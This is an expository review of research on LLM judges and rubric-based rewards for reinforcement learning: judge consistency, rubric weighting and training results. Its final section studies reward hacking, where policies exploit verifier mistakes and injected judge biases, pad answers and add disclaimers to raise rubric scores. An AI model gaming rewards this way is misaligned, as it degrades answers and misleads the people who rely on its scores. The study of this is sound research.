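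A judge could learn to write the reasons that people give without using them to decide. One test is to have it score each criterion and give an overall verdict, then fit

overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ · score₁ + b₂ · score₂ + … + error.

R², the share of the variation in verdicts that this equation explains, would be 1 if every verdict were a weighted sum of the criterion scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) uses a version that also allows interactions between criteria, and cites values from 0.10 for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. A value of 0.10 means that the criterion scores explain only 10% of the variation in verdicts. A high value is harder to interpret, because a judge that decides first and then adjusts its scores to match would also get one.

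### When the rubric does not determine a winner

A judge can score every criterion correctly and still have no basis for choosing between two answers. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and compares their cost and speed. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria but no weights, so a developer could choose either of the weightings below.

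| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under the first weighting, A scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and B scores 0.30. The second weighting reverses these scores. To pick a winner, a judge has to add its own assumption about whether cost information matters more than brevity. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion when the judge doesn't state the assumption.

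The TradeoffBench benchmark separates failures to follow the given criteria from mistakes in reading the answers. In the main test, judges received only the results of comparing two answers on five criteria, such as "A better", "B better" or "same". The instructions allowed a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on some criterion, judges had to call the result undetermined. The instructions banned weights, priorities and majority votes.

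Six open-weight models, tested without extended reasoning, made no errors in the 2,855 cases without a conflict. In the 1,345 cases with a conflict, they picked unsupported winners between 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) and 81% (GLM-4-9B) of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the models chose the same answer in 577 cases. It was always the answer that won more criteria, although the instructions banned this majority rule. But GLM-4-9B reversed its choice in 766 conflicts when the order changed, so many of its errors came from the position of the answers and not from a consistent weighting of the criteria.

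With reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. The task was harder when judges had to read the answers themselves. With the rule stated, GPT-6.1-sol still made no errors in 400 judgments of conflicts, while Qwen3-8B wrongly picked a winner in 84. When the instructions left the trade-offs open, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of these it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The required output format changed along with the instructions, which may have affected how often it stated its assumptions.

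A judge that follows the rule can also disagree with people about which answer is better on each criterion. Pan and colleagues selected 23 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers for which four people agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness favored different answers. Four reasoning judges still picked winners. GPT-6.1-sol did so in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and Qwen3.5-9B in 25 of 29. Every choice followed the rule according to the judge's own scores, but those scores didn't show the conflict, so following the rule more closely can't correct this kind of error.

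The same difficulty arises between people. The researchers applied the rule to human scores on the three criteria, without a language model, and compared the result with one person's overall preference. The result disagreed with that preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when they used the person's own scores, and in 28.8% when they used the average scores of the other three raters.

Stating even rough weights settles some conflicts. In another set of human judgments with four criteria, Pan and colleagues required each weight to be between 0.2 and 0.4 and their sum to be 1. An answer that wins three criteria and loses one then always wins overall, because the lost criterion weighs at most 0.4 and the other three add up to at least 0.6. If an answer wins two, loses one and ties one, the method leaves the pair undecided, because the two wins could weigh 0.2 each and the loss 0.4. These limits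 raised the share of pairs with a winner from 78.0% to 80.5%. The new winners disagreed with people's overall preferences 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for winners that needed no weights. During reinforcement learning, every answer needs a score, so a developer who doesn't specify the weights leaves the weighting to the judge.

### Does clearer wording help?

If judges disagree because a rubric is ambiguous, rewriting the ambiguous parts should help. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They divided each rubric into clauses and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the ones on which the judges disagreed most, adding examples where suitable ones existed. For comparison, it rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way. Han and Kim recorded their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation, but in their own version-control system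 rather than an outside registry.

On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, the edits raised agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.577 to 0.646. An alpha of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The gain of 0.069 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.046 to 0.092, and rewriting the other clauses produced no such gain. But the edits didn't bring the judges closer to the experts. The rank correlation between the judges' average score and the experts' changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

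There was no clear improvement on HealthBench or on a set of dialogues. HealthBench was a weak test because the edits affected only 15% of the cases. On all three datasets, the judges agreed slightly more with people when the editor had rewritten the other clauses than when it had rewritten the disputed ones, but these differences could be due to chance.

A likely reason is that the editor didn't know how the experts interpreted the rubric. Suppose a clause requires a summary to include the important information, and the judges disagree about whether that covers dates. Adding "including all dates" would make them agree, but it would move them away from experts who thought dates unimportant. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a few human labels to decide what those clauses should mean. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so agreement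 might increase less with a more varied panel.

Judges can also share a standard that people don't. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five judges with three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. For naturalness of language, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.356 with one another, almost the same as the 0.357 among the people, but the correlation between a judge and a person was only 0.207. On a criterion with checkable requirements, the correlation between a judge and a person was 0.418, much closer to the 0.474 among people.

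Averaging more judges doesn't solve this problem. It cancels errors when one judge scores an answer too high and another scores it too low, but not when both reward the same formal style that people find unnatural. Mukherjee and colleagues found that groups of judges converged on their shared standard rather than the human one. Training on human ratings made judges use more of the scale but barely improved how well their scores followed people's.

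### Examples, separate calls and complexity

Some changes to a rubric do bring judges' scores closer to human scores. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B as judges of student essays and of whether answers followed instructions. The judges assessed all the criteria in one call, each criterion in its own call, or each in its own call with three graded examples and any available context. The table gives rank correlations with human scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The essay rows show only the word-choice criterion for one of three essay questions.

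| Task and judge | All criteria together | One call per criterion | Separate calls, examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Essays, Llama | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Instruction following, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Instruction following, Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Asking about each criterion in a separate call made a large difference in the instruction-following task. When the judges answered all the yes-or-no questions together, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Adding examples and context improved GPT-4o's essay scores on every criterion compared with asking about all of them together, but sometimes lowered Llama's agreement compared with separate calls alone. The examples helped less in the instruction-following task, possibly because they came from different instructions with different criteria, whereas the essay examples answered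 the same question as the essay under review.

Judging each criterion in a separate call prevents the verdict on one from influencing the others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for this reason and compares the problem to the halo effect in human ratings, where a good overall impression raises the score for every quality. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the same call, even for the same answer. Separate calls take much more compute in training. With eight answers in a GRPO group and ten criteria, they require 80 judge calls per prompt instead of eight.

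More criteria don't necessarily produce better judgments. In the instruction-following task, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.536 with people when both gave one overall grade, compared with 0.464 on the checklist with separate calls. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the scoring may partly explain the gap, because the checklist score is the share of "yes" answers, which weights every question equally. Complicated rubrics also seem to reduce agreement with people. On the essay question whose overall rubric combined the most complex decisions, GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.437, compared with 0.695 and 0.629 on the other two. But the essays also differed, so the rubric may not be the only cause.

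For questions with an official answer, the wording of the criteria may hardly matter. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that once six judges had the official answer, removing the criteria and the descriptions of each level made no measurable difference. Without any scoring guidance, the judges had to work out what a good answer was, and their own ability mattered again.

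## Rubric scores as the training reward

A judge that applies its criteria imperfectly may still give a more useful reward than a judge given no criteria. Several groups have tested this by training copies of the same policy on different rewards, including rubric scores, overall grades and the outputs of trained reward models.

### From marks to a reward

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric reward as a sum of criterion scores, each multiplied by a weight. In the version that Rezaei and colleagues used, the mark mₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't:

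reward = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …) / (total of the positive weights).

An answer with every listed quality and no listed fault scores 1. Faults have negative weights, so they can push the score below 0. A developer who wants rewards between 0 and 1 sets negative scores to 0.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for the question of how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe metabolic acidosis (a dangerous excess of acid in the blood) should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 because overcorrection is risky. Suppose answer A works through the formula and recommends all 780 mEq, while answer B recommends 150 and explains why but shows no calculation.

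| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the size of the acid excess | 2 | No | No |
| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | Yes | No |

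The positive weights add up to 22, so A gets (5 + 3 + 3 − 1) / 22 = 0.45 and B gets (5 + 4) / 22 = 0.41. If these two answers formed a GRPO group, training would make A, the risky answer, more likely and B, the safe one, less likely. A stricter judge would reverse this by denying A the 3 points for the step-by-step criterion, because its full wording also calls for a reduced dose at the end. A's score would then fall to 0.32.

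Changing the weights also reverses the ranking. When Gunjal and colleagues added up marks in their experiments, they gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. With these weights, A still gets 0.45 but B gets 0.49.

Dividing scores by the total makes little difference in GRPO, which usually divides rewards by their spread within the group and so cancels any factor common to the whole group. In an algorithm that skips that step, undivided scores would give more influence to prompts with many heavily weighted criteria.

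### A sum of marks or one informed grade

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. In one version, it marked each criterion of a prompt-specific rubric, and a formula added up the marks. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave a single grade from 1 to 10. For comparison, the researchers also trained on grades that GPT-4o-mini gave without any criteria.

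The medical policies were tested on HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 grading criteria. Grading by these criteria should favour policies trained on rubrics. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and this test, so a policy could have gained by learning what that model scores highly. The science test, GPQA-Diamond, avoids both problems because its questions are multiple-choice.

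The single grade based on the rubric worked best overall, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over grades given without criteria. Adding up the marks did somewhat worse, and a fixed list of four general criteria did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what to look for, not from adding up the marks. The importance labels may not help either, since removing them in a separate test raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

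A rubric can also give the judge information it would otherwise lack, since a language model wrote most of these rubrics with access to a reference answer. Another experiment helps isolate this effect. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grade without criteria | 23.9% |
| Grade by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
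| Grade with a rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Grade with a rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Grade with the clinicians' rubric | 34.8% |

The rubric added 8.1 points when neither judge had a reference answer and 4.2 points when both rewards used one. A reference answer alone helped almost as much as a rubric alone.

The gain also depended on the judge. On medical prompts, policies trained with rubrics beat those trained without criteria by 4.7 points when the judge was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The difference was 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge, 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter one and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The gain was largest with the smallest judge, but it didn't shrink steadily as judge size increased.

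### Checklists against trained reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun et al., 2025) compares rubrics with scalar reward models. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each prompt from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored both answers on every item of a prompt-specific checklist, and programs checked items such as required keywords. The answer with the higher weighted average score became the preferred one in a training pair for DPO.

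The researchers also built training pairs using scores from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar reward model, and from the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. The table shows the policy's scores after training on each set of pairs.

| Benchmark | How it grades | Before training | Judge, no checklist | Skywork | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Programs check each instruction | 72.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 |
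| FollowBench | Share of answers that meet every constraint | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | Share of requirements met | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | Overall comparison | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | Overall comparison, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 33.4 | 41.5 | 37.1 |

The checklist did best on the three benchmarks that count satisfied requirements, and Skywork did best on the two based on which answer is better overall. The title's claim therefore holds for following detailed instructions but not for general chat. Even on instructions, the gain varies. Training with checklists made almost no difference to the IFEval scores above, which use strict marking, but it raised the score under looser marking from 75.0 to 77.3. On InFoBench, the checklist scored 84.1, close to the 83.5 of ArmoRM, another scalar model.

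The comparison with the same judge is more informative, because the checklist's advantage can't come from a stronger judge. Training with the judge but no checklist made the policy slightly worse on every measure in the table. The programs explain part of the difference, but when the researchers removed them, the policy still scored 73.8 on FollowBench.

Skywork ranks answers much more accurately than the checklist on most of RewardBench, for example 98.1% against 88.5% on reasoning. This is another case where accuracy on a benchmark doesn't predict how much a policy learns. The study's use of DPO limits what it can show about reinforcement learning, because the policy learned from fixed pairs and couldn't search for answers that exploit the checklist.

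### The same data with different rewards

*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) kept the training data and algorithm fixed and changed only the reward. The researchers turned documents into about 100,000 questions with reference answers and rubrics, and used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction tuning. The judge, Qwen3-32B, graded answers without criteria, with one general rubric covering qualities such as accuracy and clarity, or with a separate rubric for each prompt.

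| Benchmark | How it grades | No criteria | General rubric | Prompt-specific rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Programs check instructions | 34.20 | 45.66 | 54.88 |
| HealthBench | Clinicians' criteria | 44.43 | 45.97 | 41.45 |
| WritingBench | Criteria for each prompt | 38.84 | 39.19 | 38.24 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | Multiple choice | 47.56 | 49.00 | 49.36 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Final answer | 85.97 | 86.05 | 86.96 |
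| HumanEval+ (programming) | Program tests | 33.54 | 34.76 | 34.76 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | Program tests | 62.16 | 61.90 | 63.16 |
| Average | | 49.53 | 51.79 | 52.69 |

Prompt-specific rubrics had the highest average, but only because of IFEval, where they scored more than 20 points higher than grades without criteria. Without IFEval, the three averages would be 52.1, 52.8 and 52.3. The gains on knowledge, mathematics and programming were between one and two points, which could be within the variation between training runs.

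Prompt-specific rubrics did worst of the three on both HealthBench and WritingBench, even though these benchmarks grade by written criteria and so should have favoured training with rubrics. When the judge compared answers with the reference answers instead, the policy scored 50.13 on HealthBench but only 10.54 on IFEval. The reference answers evidently contained information useful for HealthBench, and the rubrics may have left some of it out.

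Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, ran a similar comparison that included a scalar reward model and varied only the reward. They used GSPO, a relative of GRPO, to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The judge was a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters.

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
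|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall grade without criteria | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Prompt-specific rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall grade | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall grade and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Compared with overall grades, rubrics made no real difference on IFEval but added 4.7 points on WritingBench, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found. One possible reason is that their policy had no instruction tuning, so it had more to learn about following instructions. The two groups also generated their rubrics differently. The type of task alone doesn't determine whether a rubric will help.

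Training with the scalar model did not improve how well the policy followed exact instructions, but it did slightly better than training with the rubric on WritingBench, even though that benchmark grades by criteria. The best result came from combining the rubric with an overall grade and using programs to check the requirements that code can verify. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a similar result, in which combining rubric rewards with rewards for verifiably correct answers did better than either alone.

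### Judging one criterion at a time

A judge that gives one overall grade has to assess several qualities and also decide how much each counts. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, argue that these steps should be separate. Their system, OpenRS, compares two answers on each criterion and gives a verdict v from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). A formula outside the judge then combines the verdicts:

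score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

If one answer is much more accurate than the other (+2, weight 3) but slightly less concise (−1, weight 1), its score is (3 × 2 − 1 × 1) / 4 = 1.25. The judge only compares the two answers, so it doesn't have to give either one an absolute score such as 7 or 8.

Comparisons also help when every answer in a GRPO group meets every criterion, because they can still give a higher reward to an answer that explains a point far better than the rest. But they can reward a meaningless difference, particularly if the judge can't declare a tie.

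There is a statistical argument for separate verdicts too. Suppose the judge's error on a single criterion has a typical size σ, and the reward averages K equally weighted criteria. The typical error of the average is

σ · √( 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · ρ ),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two criteria. With nine criteria and unrelated errors, the error shrinks to a third of σ. If ρ is 0.5, perhaps because the judge likes the answer's tone and marks everything up, it shrinks only to about three quarters of σ. Asking about each criterion in a separate call may reduce this correlation, but it can't remove a bias that affects every call.

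The argument also depends on quality being a weighted sum of the listed criteria. Weng and colleagues object that judging criteria independently can miss how parts of an answer interact. A medical answer could advise calling an ambulance in one paragraph and waiting until morning in another, and still pass a criterion for giving emergency advice. They therefore add an overall grade to the rubric score. The same problem may also help explain why Gunjal and colleagues got better results from a single grade based on the whole rubric.

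Jia and colleagues tested OpenRS by training their own 235-billion-parameter policy, using a Qwen model of the same size to judge its answers. Across five benchmarks, the policy averaged 68.4 after training with a scalar reward model and 71.3 with OpenRS. A version of OpenRS that scored answers one at a time reached 69.4.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scalar reward model | OpenRS, single answers | OpenRS, comparisons |
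|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Instructions that programs can check | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | Many instructions at once | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional understanding | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | Ability to grade writing | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |

JudgeMark-v2 accounts for almost three quarters of the total gain over the scalar model. Scores improved clearly on IFScale, hardly at all on IFEval or factual questions, and fell slightly on EQ-Bench. IFEval, IFScale and Chinese SimpleQA check specific instructions or facts, so a shared style of rubric grading can't explain the results there. But OpenRS also rewards answers for passing programmatic checks, which may have helped with instructions. The judge's size may have helped as well, since many scalar reward models are far smaller. OpenRS takes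 a lot of compute to run, as the judge occupied 128 GPUs and scoring took 45% of the time in each training step.

OpenRS lists how two answers differ, then writes new criteria for that pair. This scored 90.7 on RewardBench 2, against 86.2 for criteria written from the prompt alone. Hu and colleagues had found that criteria written from the prompt alone worked better for judges that score one answer at a time. The results are compatible because both answers in an OpenRS pair are always judged by the same criteria. During training, however, OpenRS compares every answer in a group with one randomly chosen answer from that group. Two answers can therefore still be rewarded under different criteria, which allows some of the principle drift described earlier.

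### When comparison helps

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of comparison from that of the criteria. They trained Qwen3-4B to write stories, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. For each criterion, a story's reward was the share of the other stories in its group that it beat. The full method starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, always giving half the total weight to the newest.

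GPT-5.2 then compared the trained policy's stories with the untrained policy's, judging them overall rather than by a rubric. When all the criteria applied from the start, the trained policy won 57.5% of the time if the judge had scored single answers during training and 69.6% if it had compared answers. When the criteria were introduced gradually, the figures were 55.7% and 73.9%. In a separate test, three professional annotators preferred the full method's stories 70.5% of the time.

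On HealthBench, comparing answers worked only slightly better than scoring them one at a time. With gradually added criteria, comparison improved the policy's score by 14.6%, and single-answer scoring improved it by 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the criteria. A judge can check fairly reliably whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but "a clear plot structure" is a matter of degree, so comparing two stories on it is easier than scoring one alone.

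The same experiment suggests that general criteria can match prompt-specific ones. The full method applied the same 13 general criteria to every HealthBench prompt. Training on the benchmark's own prompt-specific criteria improved the score by 13.5%. But the researchers had derived the 13 criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, so the list was well suited to the test.

Eight answers make 28 pairs, so comparing every pair on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons for each prompt. OpenRS needs far fewer because it compares each answer with only one other.

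### Preference rewards in 2026 recipes

Developers still use overall preferences alongside rubrics. Shan and Shao list Step-Audio-R1.5, a 2026 audio model, as using a preference reward model with GRPO. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe for training a 106-billion-parameter model built on GLM-4.5-Air-Base. The recipe uses a rubric judge to teach instruction following and, in its final stage, a preference reward, which the paper describes as a judge with an open-ended objective.

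The rubric stage raised IFBench, another test of checkable instructions, from 63.8 to 77.8. It also raised Multi-challenge, a rubric-graded test of long conversations, from 31.1 to 55.8. The preference stage raised the creative-writing score on Arena-Hard v2, where a judge compares whole answers, from 38.6 to 53.0. The recipe doesn't include a run with the two rewards swapped, so we can't tell whether each was the better choice for its stage. Chang and colleagues put the preference reward last because they consider it the easiest to exploit. They saw no serious reward hacking with the rubric judge, and they think this is because instruction following was close to what the policy could already do.

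## How policies exploit stated criteria

Unlike Chang and colleagues, other groups have found serious reward hacking when training with rubrics on medical and scientific questions. A policy can raise its rubric score without improving its answers if the verifier gives credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric omits faults that make the answer worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these problems separately. The distinction matters because a stronger verifier can correct the first problem but can't add missing criteria to the rubric.

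### Credit for criteria that answers don't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in separate runs on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the policy's answers against the same rubrics. Any gap between the verifier's score and the panel's therefore comes from the graders, not from the criteria.

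The researchers then looked at criteria that the verifier marks as met now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and all three panel members reject the one worth 5, the rate is 50%.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
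|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of the verifier's new credits that are wrong can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the verifier. Suppose the verifier newly credits 60 criteria correctly and 40 wrongly early in training, and 20 correctly and 40 wrongly later. The share rises from 40% to 67% because real progress has slowed, while the number of errors stays the same.

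Other results, however, point to a loss of quality. With the weak verifier, the medical policy's score on HealthBench rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong verifier, it reached 31.6% by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise in exploitation with the weak verifier, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

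The rates for the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to interpret because the panel is not clearly more accurate than the verifier. In a separate test against medical experts' verdicts, the verifier scored 80.2 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and requiring all three to agree gave 80.5. When the verifier and the panel disagree, either may be wrong, so some of the remaining "exploitation" may be the panel's error.

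Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the verifier's mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement. For example, if a criterion requires an answer to say that mitochondria supply energy and to name cellular respiration as the process, the verifier may pass an answer that mentions only the energy. In 34.6%, it treated something implied as stated, such as inferring respiration from a remark about oxygen. In the other 29.4%, it accepted something related but different, such as fermentation instead of respiration. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria might prevent some of them, though the researchers didn't test this.

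### A higher score for a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the original model with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong verifier. The panel of three models preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. On a 1-to-7 scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

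The researchers suggest this happens because the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria, which ask for a fact, a disclaimer or a style, accounted for 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria, which require an answer to avoid errors or unwanted content, accounted for 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer.

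A small rubric for the mitochondria question shows the incentive. It awards 3 points for each of three presence criteria and 1 point for avoiding a false claim, which is equivalent to a 1-point penalty for making one.

| Criterion | Weight | Short, true answer | Padded answer with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that mitochondria supply energy | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions heat production | 3 | No | Yes |
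| Mentions their role in cell death | 3 | No | Yes |
| Makes no false claim | 1 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | (3 + 1) / 10 = 0.4 | 9 / 10 = 0.9 |

GRPO would strongly reinforce the padded answer. The short answer would score higher only if the penalty exceeded the 6 points that the two additional facts earn. Even then, an answer with ten false claims would lose no more points than an answer with one.

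Presence criteria partly test accuracy. About half of the weight in these rubrics is for specific statements, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and a false version should fail. But the criteria don't test anything else the answer says.

### Is the rubric to blame?

The judges without a rubric also had instructions. They first scored answers on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and their prompt required them to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. That instruction may explain some of their preference for the original model.

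The scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of false claims rather than the share of claims that are false. An answer with one or two errors gets 5 out of 7, and an answer with three or four gets 3. If an answer grows from 10 claims with one error to 30 claims with three errors, it drops two points even though its error rate is still 10%. Roughly this seems to have happened, because as answers to a prompt met more presence criteria, the number of false claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20) but the error rate didn't (−0.01). Three errors in medical advice may well be worse than one, but the result doesn't show that a larger share of the policy's claims became false.

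The effect was weaker on HealthBench prompts, where overall quality fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original test prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria, which give 22.5% of the weight to absence. But those criteria can't explain why the policy wrote better answers there, because it hadn't trained on them. Each setting had only one training run, and the researchers acknowledge that the link between presence criteria and lower quality is a correlation.

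*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this more directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, and its score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians had agreed on and the training didn't include, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that the user needs emergency care. The trained policy replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

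The researchers then kept the wording of the criteria and changed how the marks combine. When the policy earned credit for a group of criteria only by meeting all of them, it recovered a third of the loss. When the judge scored the whole list at once, the policy recovered nearly 40%, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single grade informed by the criteria worked better than a sum of marks. Most of the loss remained in both cases. Shortening the answers by 42% made no difference. Adding up marks therefore causes part of the decline in medicine, because a policy can make up for a missed decision with easy points on other criteria.

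The incentive was visible before any training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changes it.

In medicine, judges without a rubric again preferred the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained policy. A verdict without a rubric can thus depend heavily on the judge, and training on rubrics doesn't make answers worse in every field.

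### Which judge biases a policy finds first

In ordinary training, researchers can't tell when a policy begins to exploit a judge's bias, because they don't know all of the judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this by adding a known bias in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric, and another adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer contains a chosen feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific format.

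Qwen3-4B was trained separately with a bonus for each feature, on instruction-following prompts and on HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus while the rubric score stalled or fell. The exceptions were blessings in instruction following and the special format on HealthBench, possibly because the policy rarely produced these features in those runs.

To explain the timing, the researchers calculated an odds ratio for the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a good answer contains the feature divided by the odds that any other answer does. If 20% of good answers and 10% of the others contain it, the ratio is (0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90) = 2.25.

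| Feature | Prompts | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| Particular format | Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |

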